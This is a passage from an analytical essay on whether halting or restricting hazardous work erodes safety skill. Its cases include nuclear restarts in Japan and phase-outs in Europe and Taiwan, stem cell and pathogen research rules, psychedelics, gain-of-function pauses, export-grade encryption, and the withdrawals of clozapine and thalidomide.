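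Neither fault is good evidence that the operators had forgotten anything. A wrong setting can go unnoticed for years in a working plant too, and the second alarm was oversensitive. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reboots after delay*, plant head Takeyuki Inagaki defended the decision to shut down and investigate. A more experienced crew might have recognised the alarm as harmless and saved some time. But if inexperience makes operators stop whenever they're unsure, it costs the plant money without making it less safe.

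According to the argument about lost skill, operators would make a different mistake, which is to miss or dismiss a faint sign of real trouble. Japan's fifteen restarts cannot rule that out. Serious accidents are rare even with experienced crews, so fifteen restarts are too few to show whether accidents have become more likely.

There is more evidence of poor discipline. The regulator finished its safety review of Tepco's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in 2017, but security breaches and late safety upgrades then delayed the restart for years. In January 2026 it emerged that another company, Chubu Electric, had submitted fraudulent data about earthquake risk at its idle Hamaoka plant. The shutdown did give companies a motive to cheat, because an idle plant earns nothing, but misconduct predates it. Tepco admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records at reactors that were in regular use.

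### Countries that chose to stop

Sweden's parliament decided in 1980 to phase out nuclear power. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, it also forbade anyone to draw up designs, estimate costs or order equipment for a new reactor in the country. Critics called this the "thought ban", a misleading name because the law covered only these preparations. Universities could still teach and do research, and most Swedish reactors kept running, so operators and inspectors stayed in practice. Parliament has since repealed the ban.

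Sweden lost its reactor designers. A Swedish company, Asea-Atom, had designed nine of the country's twelve power reactors, but its successor sold the nuclear business to foreign owners in 2000. Both suppliers on the state power company Vattenfall's 2025 shortlist for new reactors were foreign. Parliament's ban probably had little to do with this. Sweden had completed its last two reactors in 1985, already planned to close its reactors and had no use for more, so hardly anyone was about to do the work the ban covered. As in France, a lack of orders would have ended most of this work even without a law.

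Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023. It still has to dismantle them and look after their waste for a very long time, and some of its neighbours run reactors close to the border, so it still needs people who can judge reactor safety. The government has funded research and training to keep those skills, and GRS, a German safety organisation, continues to follow events at reactors around the world.

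It is too soon to say whether this will work, because most of the experts learned their jobs when Germany still had reactors of its own. The answer will become clearer when they retire and their successors have only studied other countries' plants. French inspectors kept their judgement by visiting running reactors, and German inspectors will increasingly have to go abroad for that experience.

Belgium reversed its nuclear phase-out while some of its reactors were still running. A 2003 law required all seven to close by 2025, but parliament repealed it that year, when five had closed or were about to. In April 2026 the government opened exclusive talks to buy the whole nuclear business of the reactors' owner, Engie, including its staff and specialist subsidiaries, according to the software company Octave's *Restarting nuclear reactors*. The government hopes to restart Tihange 1, which closed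 in 2025. Tihange 3 is still running on the same site, so people who had worked on Tihange 1 could stay in practice there. Seeking to include the staff in the purchase suggests that the government does not think buying the plants alone would be enough.

Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025, days after its parliament had changed the law to let old reactors apply for longer licences. In a referendum that August, most voters supported restarting the plant, but there were too few yes votes for the result to count. Bloomberg reported that in 2024 Taiwan was already looking for ways to retain staff from its closed plants in case it later wanted a new kind of reactor. Unlike Belgian staff, they have no working power reactor at home to practise on, so Taiwan would have to retrain them on simulators or send them abroad, much as Japan had to with its boiling-water crews.

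## Does restricting research slow the learning of safety?

Reactor builders and operators lost skills, whereas a restriction on research mostly prevents people from gaining knowledge. Wildavsky worried most about this kind of loss. It is hard to measure because nobody can list the discoveries that a rule prevented. The best available method is to compare a restricted field with a similar unrestricted one.

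A restriction can reduce the amount of research, and it can move research to other countries, other funders or people working illegally. Neither of these necessarily makes anyone less safe, so a claim that a restriction worsened safety needs its own evidence. The evidence for each effect varies a great deal between cases.

| Restriction | Less research | Research moved | Worse safety |
|---|---|---|---|
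| US funding limits on human embryonic stem cells, 2001 | Measured | Partly measured | Not studied |
| US security laws on anthrax and Ebola, 2001–2002 | Measured: more papers, but fewer per dollar | Partly measured | Inferred |
| Bans on psychedelic drugs, around 1970 | Clear, but the cause is disputed | Known from personal accounts | Inferred |
| US limits on virus experiments, 2014 and 2025 | Only the affected projects counted | Not measured | Inferred |
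| US limits on exporting encryption, 1990s | Not measured | Known from examples | Measured, as vulnerable websites |

### Stem cells after 2001

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Extracting the cells destroyed the embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to existing cell lines (populations of cells grown from a single source). Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money.

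The policy set a condition on government funding but did not ban the research. The government had made no grants for this work before, so in one sense the policy expanded funding. But the Clinton administration had invited proposals, and scientists had expected better terms. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved cell lines, so those lines were of little use for developing treatments.

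In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated the policy's effect on American research. They counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 important pre-policy papers on human embryonic stem cells, then did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Research on RNA interference also began growing rapidly in 1998, with much of the early work done in the United States, but no such policy affected it. If science was just growing faster abroad, the American share of follow-up work should have fallen in both fields. The estimated effect is how much further it fell for stem cells.

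| Papers published in | American shortfall in stem cell research |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

By 2007 the gap was too small to detect statistically. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from anything federally funded. Working with foreigners also helped. Papers with only American authors fell the most, while papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State funding came too late to explain the start of the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to fund research projects, did so in December 2005.

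The 2001 figure is a little suspicious. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers from 2001 must have been under way before Bush's announcement in August. They attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the election, when the new administration froze proposals already submitted. That is plausible, but it would mean that much of the damage came from not knowing what the rule would be.

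The result also depends on what the research is compared with. The American shortfall appears only in 2002 and 2003 when the comparison is with other kinds of stem cell research. Furman and colleagues think this comparison is misleading because scientists who stopped working with human embryos could easily switch to adult or animal cells, so the policy affected the comparison group too.

American stem cell scientists therefore seem to have lost a few years rather than the ability to do the work. Laboratories in Britain, Israel and elsewhere kept doing the research, and so did privately funded Americans. However, the method cannot detect work that took an entirely new direction, and an important example appeared just as the data end. In 2006 and 2007, researchers in Japan and the United States, including Thomson, found ways to turn ordinary cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells.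 Supporters of the policy later argued that it had encouraged this search, which is possible but hard to test.

The study is strong evidence that a funding rule can reduce and redirect research, and that well-connected researchers can work around the rule, but it does not measure safety.

### Anthrax and Ebola

Research on dangerous pathogens fits the argument more closely, because it produces vaccines and treatments. In 2001, anthrax spores mailed to American addresses infected 22 people, five of whom died. Congress responded with two laws, in 2001 and 2002, that required laboratories to register any listed pathogens they held, secure them, and have the government vet everyone with access. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman later warned that such rules could hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable to attacks and epidemics.

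Dias and colleagues looked for this effect in 2010 by comparing the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola with the number on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not cover. Morse (2015) gives their main results in *Pathogen Security*.

| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
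| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

The annual number of papers on these pathogens rose markedly after the biosecurity laws, because the government was spending far more on studying them, but the number of papers per dollar fell. The headline of *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, which reported the anthrax figures in The Scientist when the study came out, is therefore too strong.

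The laws don't explain all of that fall, since it also happened in *Klebsiella* research. The cost per paper rose by a factor of 5.7 for anthrax, 2.3 for Ebola and 1.5 for *Klebsiella*. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves an unexplained increase by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

Even this probably overstates the laws' effect. *Klebsiella* research did not get the same sudden increase in funding, and a field that does is likely to spend some of the money on buildings, equipment and less promising projects. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research people were doing, and animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive. The laws did impose some costs, and about 40% of the researchers in a 2004–2005 survey said they had spent research money on security upgrades. These other explanations are good, though Morse had some reason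 to look for them because he had helped to design an earlier version of the rules.

The effects on collaboration were mixed. More institutions took part in the research after 2002. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but less common for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules on possessing pathogens did not apply to that anthrax work, so they can't have caused the decline directly. Most of the researchers Dias and colleagues interviewed thought collaboration had increased, but they complained that transferring samples had become slow and tedious.

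More worryingly, new scientists entered the field in large numbers and many soon left, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Some may have been students who changed subject after their degrees. Benkard also attributed Lockheed's lost experience mainly to high turnover. In a laboratory, high turnover could mean that more of the people handling dangerous pathogens are beginners, but this is an inference, because the study did not look at accidents.

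The accident records cannot show whether restricting research slows the learning of safety. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of possible losses or releases of listed pathogens. None involved a theft, and investigators confirmed only one loss, in a period with 3,412 transfers between laboratories. There are no comparable earlier records, because before 2003 a laboratory had to register only if it sent or received a listed pathogen.

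Casadevall and Relman also suggested that many curators destroyed their collections of microbes rather than register them. If so, that loss could last longer than a loss of skill, since a scientist can retrain but may never find the same strain again. Morse replied that officials tried to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that nobody knows how many disappeared or how many would have disappeared anyway for lack of money.

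Keeping experts in practice may also put people at risk. The Justice Department traced the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters to a federal laboratory, so the attack apparently depended on materials, and probably skills, that the government was maintaining for defence. Restricting access to them might reduce that danger even if it slowed useful research. In a later survey, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, so most seem to accept this trade-off in principle.

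### Psychedelic drugs

The longest interruption was in research on psychedelics, such as LSD and psilocybin (the active substance in "magic mushrooms"). Psychiatrists studied them intensively in the 1950s and early 1960s. Lester Grinspoon and James Bakalar, in *Psychedelic Drugs Reconsidered* (1979), reported more than a thousand clinical papers covering about 40,000 patients. In 1970 Congress placed the drugs in the most restricted legal category, for substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and an international treaty followed in 1971.

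Research remained legal, but researchers needed special permission and hardly anybody would fund them. The decline also had other causes. Sandoz, the main manufacturer of LSD, had stopped supplying it in 1965. The historian Matthew Oram argues in *The Trials of Psychedelic Therapy* (2018) that much of the trouble started with a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work. Psychedelic therapy combined a drug with hours of personal attention, which made it very hard to test the way regulators wanted. On this account, research would have shrunk even if Congress had left the drugs legal.

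Some safety knowledge was still available in print when trials resumed. In 1960 the psychiatrist Sidney Cohen published a survey of 44 researchers who had given LSD or mescaline to about 5,000 people on some 25,000 occasions. They reported lasting psychotic reactions in roughly one in a thousand experimental volunteers and two in a thousand psychiatric patients. The figures relied on researchers' memories and willingness to report harm, but they indicated who was most at risk.

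Some knowledge of how to run psychedelic studies safely survived in people who had worked on them. William Richards had worked on a psychedelic research programme in Maryland that lasted into the 1970s. Decades later he helped to start a new programme at Johns Hopkins University, whose first major psilocybin study appeared in 2006. In 2008 he co-wrote safety guidelines for the field, which covered how to screen volunteers, prepare them and look after them while the drug was acting. Like Collins's laser builders when they succeeded, the new programme had someone who had done the work before. If the gap had been sixty years instead of thirty, nobody with his experience would have been left.

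Practice also continued outside the law. According to Myron Stolaroff's *The Secret Chief* (1997), the Californian psychologist Leo Zeff kept treating people with psychedelics in secret and introduced perhaps 150 other therapists to the method. Indigenous communities in Mexico and elsewhere kept their ceremonial traditions, which did not depend on psychiatrists. Kurzweil's prediction that a ban would drive work underground was therefore right about psychedelics, where the materials are fairly easy to obtain and a therapist can work alone.

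Underground practice is a poor way to learn about safety, though. A therapist who harms a client has a strong reason to hide it, so other therapists don't hear about it. In Madsen and Desai's study, organizations that launched rockets learned most from failures that everyone could see.

Scientists have since recovered some of this hidden experience. Nayak and colleagues (2021) searched accounts that drug users had posted online and found 62 of people combining a psychedelic with lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. Nearly half described a seizure. People are probably more likely to write about a frightening experience than a dull one, so the true rate may be much lower, but the reports are still an important warning that ordinary clinical research might have produced decades earlier. Several widely used antidepressants also came onto the market during the gap, so researchers had to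 study from scratch how these drugs interact with psychedelics.

Participants in psychedelic trials can usually tell whether they have taken the drug or a placebo, which makes it hard to know how much of any improvement comes from expecting one. Researchers knew this in the 1960s, and it was still one of the main objections in 2024, when advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 10 to 1 that the benefits of therapy with MDMA, a related drug, did not outweigh its risks. The advisers were also concerned about missing safety data and misconduct by therapists. The FDA declined to approve the treatment that August.

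Not all of this was relearning, because nobody had solved the placebo problem before the gap. Researchers recovered the old safety routines fairly easily, with help from the literature and a few people who had worked on the earlier studies. The larger loss was probably some thirty years of trials that would have shown sooner whether the treatments worked and whom they harmed.

### Pauses on virus experiments

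The dispute over virus research is about whether the restricted work produces safety knowledge. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or infecting new hosts. Supporters think it helps scientists recognise threats and design vaccines. Critics think the knowledge isn't worth the risk of an accident that starts a pandemic.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Unlike the Asilomar moratorium on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, which scientists called themselves, this pause was imposed by the government. It initially affected 21 projects. Some researchers complained that it had stopped work needed to test treatments for MERS, which was then causing outbreaks in the Middle East. The National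 Institutes of Health eventually exempted ten of the projects, five of them on MERS. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

Nobody seems to have measured how the pause affected preparedness, the way Furman and colleagues measured stem cell research. Several Covid-19 vaccines relied on a way of stabilising the virus's spike protein that scientists had worked out for MERS. They published it in 2017, during the pause, which did not cover that work. This suggests that a narrow restriction can leave the most useful research unaffected, though it can't show what the halted projects would have contributed.

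The current restrictions are much broader. They began with a May 2025 order that paused federal funding for gain-of-function research until the government had written a new policy, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended antibody studies had no direct connection with the pathogen.

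*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It defines this as work that could seriously harm society and that involves any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. A new independent body must first review any project that might meet this definition, normally within 90 days. The policy does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures or most purely computational research, and it allows faster reviews in a health emergency. The funding ban does not cover privately funded research, but institutions that conduct federally funded research of this kind must report it.

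Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November 2026 as the date the policy would take effect. But under its own terms, the 2025 suspension continues until the funding agencies have published detailed guidance and set up the review system. The guidance is due by mid-January 2027.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on what the research might lead to. The new rules can therefore cover dangerous pathogens that were not on the list, but scientists will find it harder to know whether the rules apply to them. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins,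 thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. If the stem cell case is a guide, uncertainty about what the rules cover could reduce research well beyond the projects that the policy forbids.

The American Society for Microbiology said the policy "will impede our ability as a nation" to deal with infectious disease and future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to fund safer facilities and better training instead. The NIH director defended the policy in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arguing that the restricted research could itself seriously endanger American lives.

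Both are predictions, and the microbiologists' is more convincing for broad suspensions that also halt tuberculosis or antibody studies than for suspensions limited to the few experiments most likely to produce a pandemic virus. The emergency exception would also be less useful after a long halt, because a laboratory that has lost its trained staff can't resume work the day it gets permission. But not doing an experiment is certain to remove its accident risk immediately, while the value of what it might have taught is speculative. Even a fairly large loss of knowledge might be worth accepting where an accident could kill millions.

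### Weak encryption that outlived the rule

There is direct evidence that a restriction on cryptography made people less safe, even without any loss of skill. During the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption much like a weapon and limited its export, so software companies that wanted to sell abroad had to include weaker versions. The limits were meant to keep messages secure against ordinary criminals but readable by the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency.

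The rules did not keep the knowledge in the country. Printed books were exempt, so in 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code on paper, sent the books to Europe legally, and had volunteers scan the pages and rebuild the program. This method probably would not work for a TEA laser. A program's source code is almost entirely explicit knowledge, so the need for tacit knowledge, which slows the spread of weapons, did little to slow the spread of encryption.

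The US government largely dropped the limits in 2000, but the weak modes stayed in the software that secures web traffic, because removing them might have cut off users with old programs. In March 2015 researchers scanned secure sites among the million most popular domains and found that 8.4% still accepted an export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers use to agree on a secret key. Their paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describes Logjam, an attack that exploited this.

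Up-to-date browsers never requested the weak mode, but an attacker between a browser and a website could change the browser's request so that the website replied with a weak key. The website's signed reply did not include the mode, so the browser accepted it. Most of the weak connections relied on one of two prime numbers. After about a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. FREAK, an attack disclosed a few months earlier, had used bugs in particular programs to exploit export-grade versions of a different method, RSA.

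The paper shows that systems were vulnerable to Logjam, but it does not show that criminals used it to steal anything. The problem was also fairly easy to fix once people knew about it. Browser makers began rejecting the short keys, and website operators could switch the old mode off. The harm would have been greater if an attacker had found the flaw first. Bhargavan, one of the researchers behind FREAK, warned in slides that "Obsolete crypto can bite you decades later".

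The hazard came from the restriction's design. A complete ban on exporting secure web software would have left no weak mode to exploit, but it would also have given foreign users no protection. The compromise required companies to build a deliberately weak mode, and the rule's repeal didn't require anyone to remove it.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* also found a gap in knowledge that no restriction had caused. Mathematicians who study these codes knew that one long calculation on a shared prime would make every connection using that prime easy to break. The engineers who installed the software apparently did not know this, or had overlooked it, and millions of servers used the same few primes. Both groups had stayed active in their fields but did not communicate enough with each other.

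## When has a halt left ability intact or made practice safer?

After some halts, people handled a hazard better than before, which the argument about lost skill gives no reason to expect. The clearest cases involve two drugs that had killed or injured people. Companies withdrew them, and doctors later used them under strict rules.

### Clozapine

Clozapine treats schizophrenia, including in some patients whom no other drug helps. In about 1% to 2% of patients it causes agranulocytosis, an almost complete loss of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, which can make an ordinary infection fatal. *A Historical Perspective of Clozapine* (Hippius, 1999) reports that eight Finnish patients taking clozapine with other drugs died of agranulocytosis in 1974. The maker, Sandoz, withdrew the drug from sale and suspended trials elsewhere. Patients who had been doing well relapsed, German psychiatrists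 protested, and a few countries allowed the drug again under strict controls.

Gilbert Honigfeld, who ran the American trials for Sandoz, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Treat Schizophrenia* that the company stopped its main study in 1975, with 151 of a planned 300 patients enrolled. It kept supplying the drug to patients who were already benefiting, and Honigfeld agreed whenever a doctor asked to add another patient. Colleagues in Basel collected reports of agranulocytosis from around the world, beginning with 18 from Finland and eventually reaching a total of about 200.

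They learned from these reports how to prevent the deaths. *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues, 1998) explains that up to half of the patients died when doctors recognised the condition only after an infection had set in. Nobody died when a blood test detected it first and doctors stopped the drug promptly. White cell counts usually fell over several weeks, so a weekly test would catch most cases in time.

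The FDA rejected clozapine in about 1983 but described the trial it wanted. In that trial, 30% of patients on clozapine improved, compared with 4% of those on an older drug. The agency approved clozapine in September 1989 on condition that Sandoz set up a monitoring system. Pharmacists could dispense only a week's supply at a time, and only with a current blood count, a policy known as "no blood, no drug". A national registry prevented anyone who had already had the reaction from getting the drug again. Britain had relicensed clozapine with compulsory blood counts earlier that year, according to *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias. Developments, genetics, ethnicity and disparity*.

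Between 1990 and 1994, 99,502 Americans took clozapine under these rules. Honigfeld and colleagues counted 382 cases of agranulocytosis and 12 deaths. At the old rate of 1%, there would have been 995 cases, and they would have expected up to 149 deaths.

The figure of 149 is doubtful. It is based on the death rate from the same condition in patients taking a different drug, given as about 20%, but 20% of 995 is 199. Novartis, the successor to Sandoz, also funded the work and had employed most of the team. A more cautious estimate uses only the 382 cases that occurred. If 15% to 20% of those patients had died, there would have been 57 to 76 deaths instead of 12. Better treatment may explain some of the difference, since a drug that stimulates white cell production went on sale in the United States in 1991. But milder falls in white cells were about as common under the new rules (2.95% of patients)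 as in the earlier trials (2.8%). The drug was apparently just as toxic to white cells, and monitoring probably stopped many mild cases from becoming severe.

Wildavsky would have pointed out that this knowledge came from use, since all 200 or so reports concerned people who had taken the drug. But ordinary use had not produced the safety routine. In the 1970s, before the value of close monitoring was clear, doctors did only an estimated 30% to 45% of the blood tests, compared with 97% under the American rules. The deaths and the withdrawal gave Sandoz a strong reason to find out who died and why, and the FDA then made testing compulsory.

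The halt also harmed patients. Most Americans who needed clozapine waited fourteen years for it, and for much of that time nobody had a serious plan to bring it back. Patients taking clozapine are less likely to kill themselves, so the delay probably led to deaths, perhaps more than the drug would have caused if doctors had monitored patients properly from 1975.

The compulsory American programme ended on 13 June 2025. The FDA still recommends the blood tests, but pharmacists no longer need to see the results (FDA, 2025). The agency found that prescribers understand the risk better than they did in 1989 and that medical training now covers it more widely. Patients and carers had also complained that the programme could make the drug hard to get. If the FDA is right, a rule introduced after a halt has become a professional habit, though it is too early to tell whether doctors will keep to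 it now that the rule is gone.

### Thalidomide

Companies began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s and promoted it to pregnant women. About 10,000 children were born with malformations, most visibly of the arms and legs. The German maker, Grünenthal, decided to withdraw it in November 1961. *A history of thalidomide in India* describes how researchers then studied the harm it did to embryos and its possible new uses. Jacob Sheskin, who treated leprosy patients in Jerusalem, found that it relieved erythema nodosum leprosum, a painful inflammatory complication of the disease. Doctors used it for this from 1965.

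Thalidomide's best use was therefore discovered after its withdrawal. *Supervisory Review of NDA 20-785* (Woodcock, 1998), the FDA's assessment of the drug, describes a trial in Caracas in which patients improved after 92% of week-long courses of thalidomide and 27% of placebo courses. The FDA had never approved thalidomide, but a leprosy hospital in Louisiana gave it to patients as an experimental drug for more than twenty years, often making up the doses from imported bulk powder. By the time Celgene applied to sell it, doctors had decades of experience with the drug, even though the FDA expected only about 100 new American patients a year to need it.

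The FDA approved thalidomide in July 1998 and, for the first time, used its power to restrict a drug's distribution. It required women who could become pregnant to use two forms of contraception and to have a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours of starting treatment (FDA, 1998). They then had weekly tests for a month, and one every two or four weeks after that. According to *S.T.E.P.S*, a description of these controls, Celgene based them partly on experience with clozapine, another drug that had been withdrawn, and with isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects.

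*Thalidomide use in the US* covers the roughly 124,000 patients registered by the end of 2004. Most were taking the drug for cancer by then, and only about 6,000 were women who could become pregnant. One of these women became pregnant during treatment and miscarried, and two others had been pregnant before they started. The controls evidently worked, although 69 of the 72 positive pregnancy tests were false.

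In Brazil, by contrast, doctors kept using thalidomide without such controls. The country allowed the drug for leprosy from 1965 but did not publish rules for controlling it until the late 1990s, according to Machado de Jesus, Santana and Leite (2020), in *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*. Researchers reported 33 Brazilian cases of malformation from the drug between 1969 and 1995, years after the danger was well known. In the ten cases for which a birth-defects study had reports, every mother had leprosy and had taken thalidomide while pregnant.

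Brazil has far more leprosy than the United States and many poorly equipped clinics, so the two countries' records are not directly comparable. But three decades of practice had not made Brazilian doctors reliably safe with thalidomide. Stricter rules introduced in 2011 have not solved the problem. Officials received five reports of women taking the drug while pregnant between 2015 and 2018, and the health ministry still had no working version of the national patient register the rules required.

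### Recombinant DNA

The moratorium on recombinant DNA began before the research had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with other DNA. He also planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed that step in 1971 after other scientists objected.

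Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) shows that scientists had reason to worry about safety practice. Many molecular biologists had only basic training in handling dangerous microbes. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with a cotton plug for protection. They learned little about safety from their daily work, probably because they had seen nothing go badly wrong.

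In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange) or to other viral DNA. The letter also called for an international meeting in early 1975. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium, despite protests.

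About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume the halted experiments under safety rules. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted their statement as interim rules the next day, about seven months after the letter calling for the halt. At the rate Lockheed lost experience, people would have lost about a quarter of what they knew in a complete stop of seven months, but these scientists had stopped only a few experiments and continued all their other work.

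The full rules, issued in July 1976, matched precautions to the estimated danger. Laboratory levels ranged from P1, which required only ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers. Riskier work also required *E. coli* weakened so that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. This requirement led Roy Curtiss's group in Alabama to create a suitable strain, which gave researchers a new safety measure. The rules allowed for amendment, and the NIH relaxed them substantially from the end of 1978 as researchers came to think the dangers were small.

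The rules did slow some people down. In *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), Stephen Hall describes how a Harvard team trying to make insulin in bacteria had to travel to a British military laboratory in 1978 to use a P4 facility. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by using synthetic genes, and succeeded first.

Some scientists thought the pause and the precautions were unnecessary. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter but was one of four or five people to vote against the Asilomar statement. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale had warned that precautions would use up grants and delay the control of cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. None of the feared disasters has happened, so these critics may have been right about the danger. But nobody could know that in 1974, and a seven-month delay was worth accepting for time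 to consider the risks.

Others thought the agenda was too narrow. Berg chose the participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and the French scientist Philippe Kourilsky regretted the absence of ecologists. The organisers also left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. These were serious omissions, though trying to settle these issues at the meeting might have prolonged the moratorium for years. The case is good evidence that a short, narrow halt can leave skills intact, but because there were no accidents before or after, it can't show that the halt prevented any harm.

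### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy for a liver disorder. The vector, a modified cold virus that carried the new gene into his cells, had set off a massive immune reaction. The FDA found that the team had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and in January 2000 it halted the university's gene therapy trials. Some other institutions suspended theirs, and investors became wary, but research continued in many laboratories.

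Many later therapies used a different vector, adeno-associated virus (AAV), which provokes a weaker immune response. The halt may have sped up this change a little. James Wilson, whose laboratory had run the Pennsylvania trial, turned to AAV, and his group discovered new types, including one used in a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that the FDA approved in 2019. But other researchers had already given AAV to patients with cystic fibrosis in the 1990s, so it would probably have come into wider use anyway. AAV isn't harmless either, and four boys died after receiving very high doses in a later trial for a muscle disease.

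The field's other big safety lesson came from trials that had not stopped. Doctors in Paris and London treated twenty boys born without a working immune system, using a virus to insert the missing gene into their DNA. Most of the boys gained working immune systems, but in five the virus switched on nearby cancer-causing genes and they developed leukaemia, and one of the five died. In 1986 scientists had published a virus design that reduced this risk, but these trials did not use it. In a 2014 report on nine boys treated with a virus of that type, none had developed leukaemia.

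Gene therapy researchers learned how serious the danger was when their treatments harmed patients, much as Wildavsky would have predicted, although the remedy had been published years earlier. The field survived the interruption well, but there is little sign that the interruption itself led to safer vectors.

### German aviation after Versailles

After the First World War, the Allies wanted Germany to lose its ability to wage war in the air. The Treaty of Versailles forbade it to have an air force. The Allies also stopped it from building any aircraft for a time, and limited the size and performance of its civil aircraft until 1926.

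The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force but did not ban gliders. From 1920 enthusiasts competed every year on the Wasserkuppe, a mountain in central Germany, and Willy Messerschmitt, who later designed fighters, built gliders for the contests. German firms set up factories abroad, Dornier in Italy and Junkers in the Soviet Union. The army kept a group of flying officers, and from 1925 to 1933 it ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, which trained more than a hundred pilots. James Corum's *The Luftwaffe* (1997) stresses that a small hidden air staff kept studying air warfare throughout the 1920s. Germany announced its new air force in 1935, and by 1939 it had one of the strongest in the world.

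The restriction failed because the ability survived, though less so in engine building, which gliding could not teach. When the Messerschmitt Bf 109 fighter first flew in 1935, it used a British Rolls-Royce engine because its intended German engine was not ready. Germany caught up within a few years, under a government willing to spend almost anything on rearmament.

### Which conditions mattered?

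Perhaps these abilities survived because research continued, specialists stayed employed, and somebody stated at the start how the halt could end.

| Halt | Research continued? | Specialists stayed in work? | Way back stated at the start? | Time until approval or open resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 months |
| Clozapine in the US, 1975 | A little | Yes | No | 14 years |
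| Thalidomide, 1961 | Yes, for leprosy | Yes | No | 37 years (first US approval) |
| German military aviation, 1919 | Yes, partly in secret | Yes | No | about 15 years |

Only the recombinant DNA moratorium met the third condition, a stated way to end the halt, so an ability can evidently survive without one. Having one seems to shorten the halt rather than preserve the ability. In 1976 Honigfeld thought clozapine was finished. He began an application only in 1981, after hearing informally that the FDA might accept a drug with serious side effects if doctors could control them. Vague conditions also cause trouble. The FDA would not say what kind of monitoring system it would accept, so Sandoz designed a very elaborate one to be sure of approval.

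Research did stop in the case of nomifensine, an antidepressant that its German maker withdrew in the 1980s after it damaged some patients' blood. Hippius told Healy, in *The founding of the CINP and the discovery of clozapine*, that the company had acted too quickly and that the drug had no successor because work on similar drugs had stopped completely. That is one psychiatrist's opinion, and it is somewhat exaggerated, since bupropion, an antidepressant that acts on the same two chemical messengers in the brain, returned to the American market in 1989 at a lower maximum dose after being withdrawn over seizures. Patients had other antidepressants, so fewer doctors had a reason to fight for nomifensine than for clozapine.

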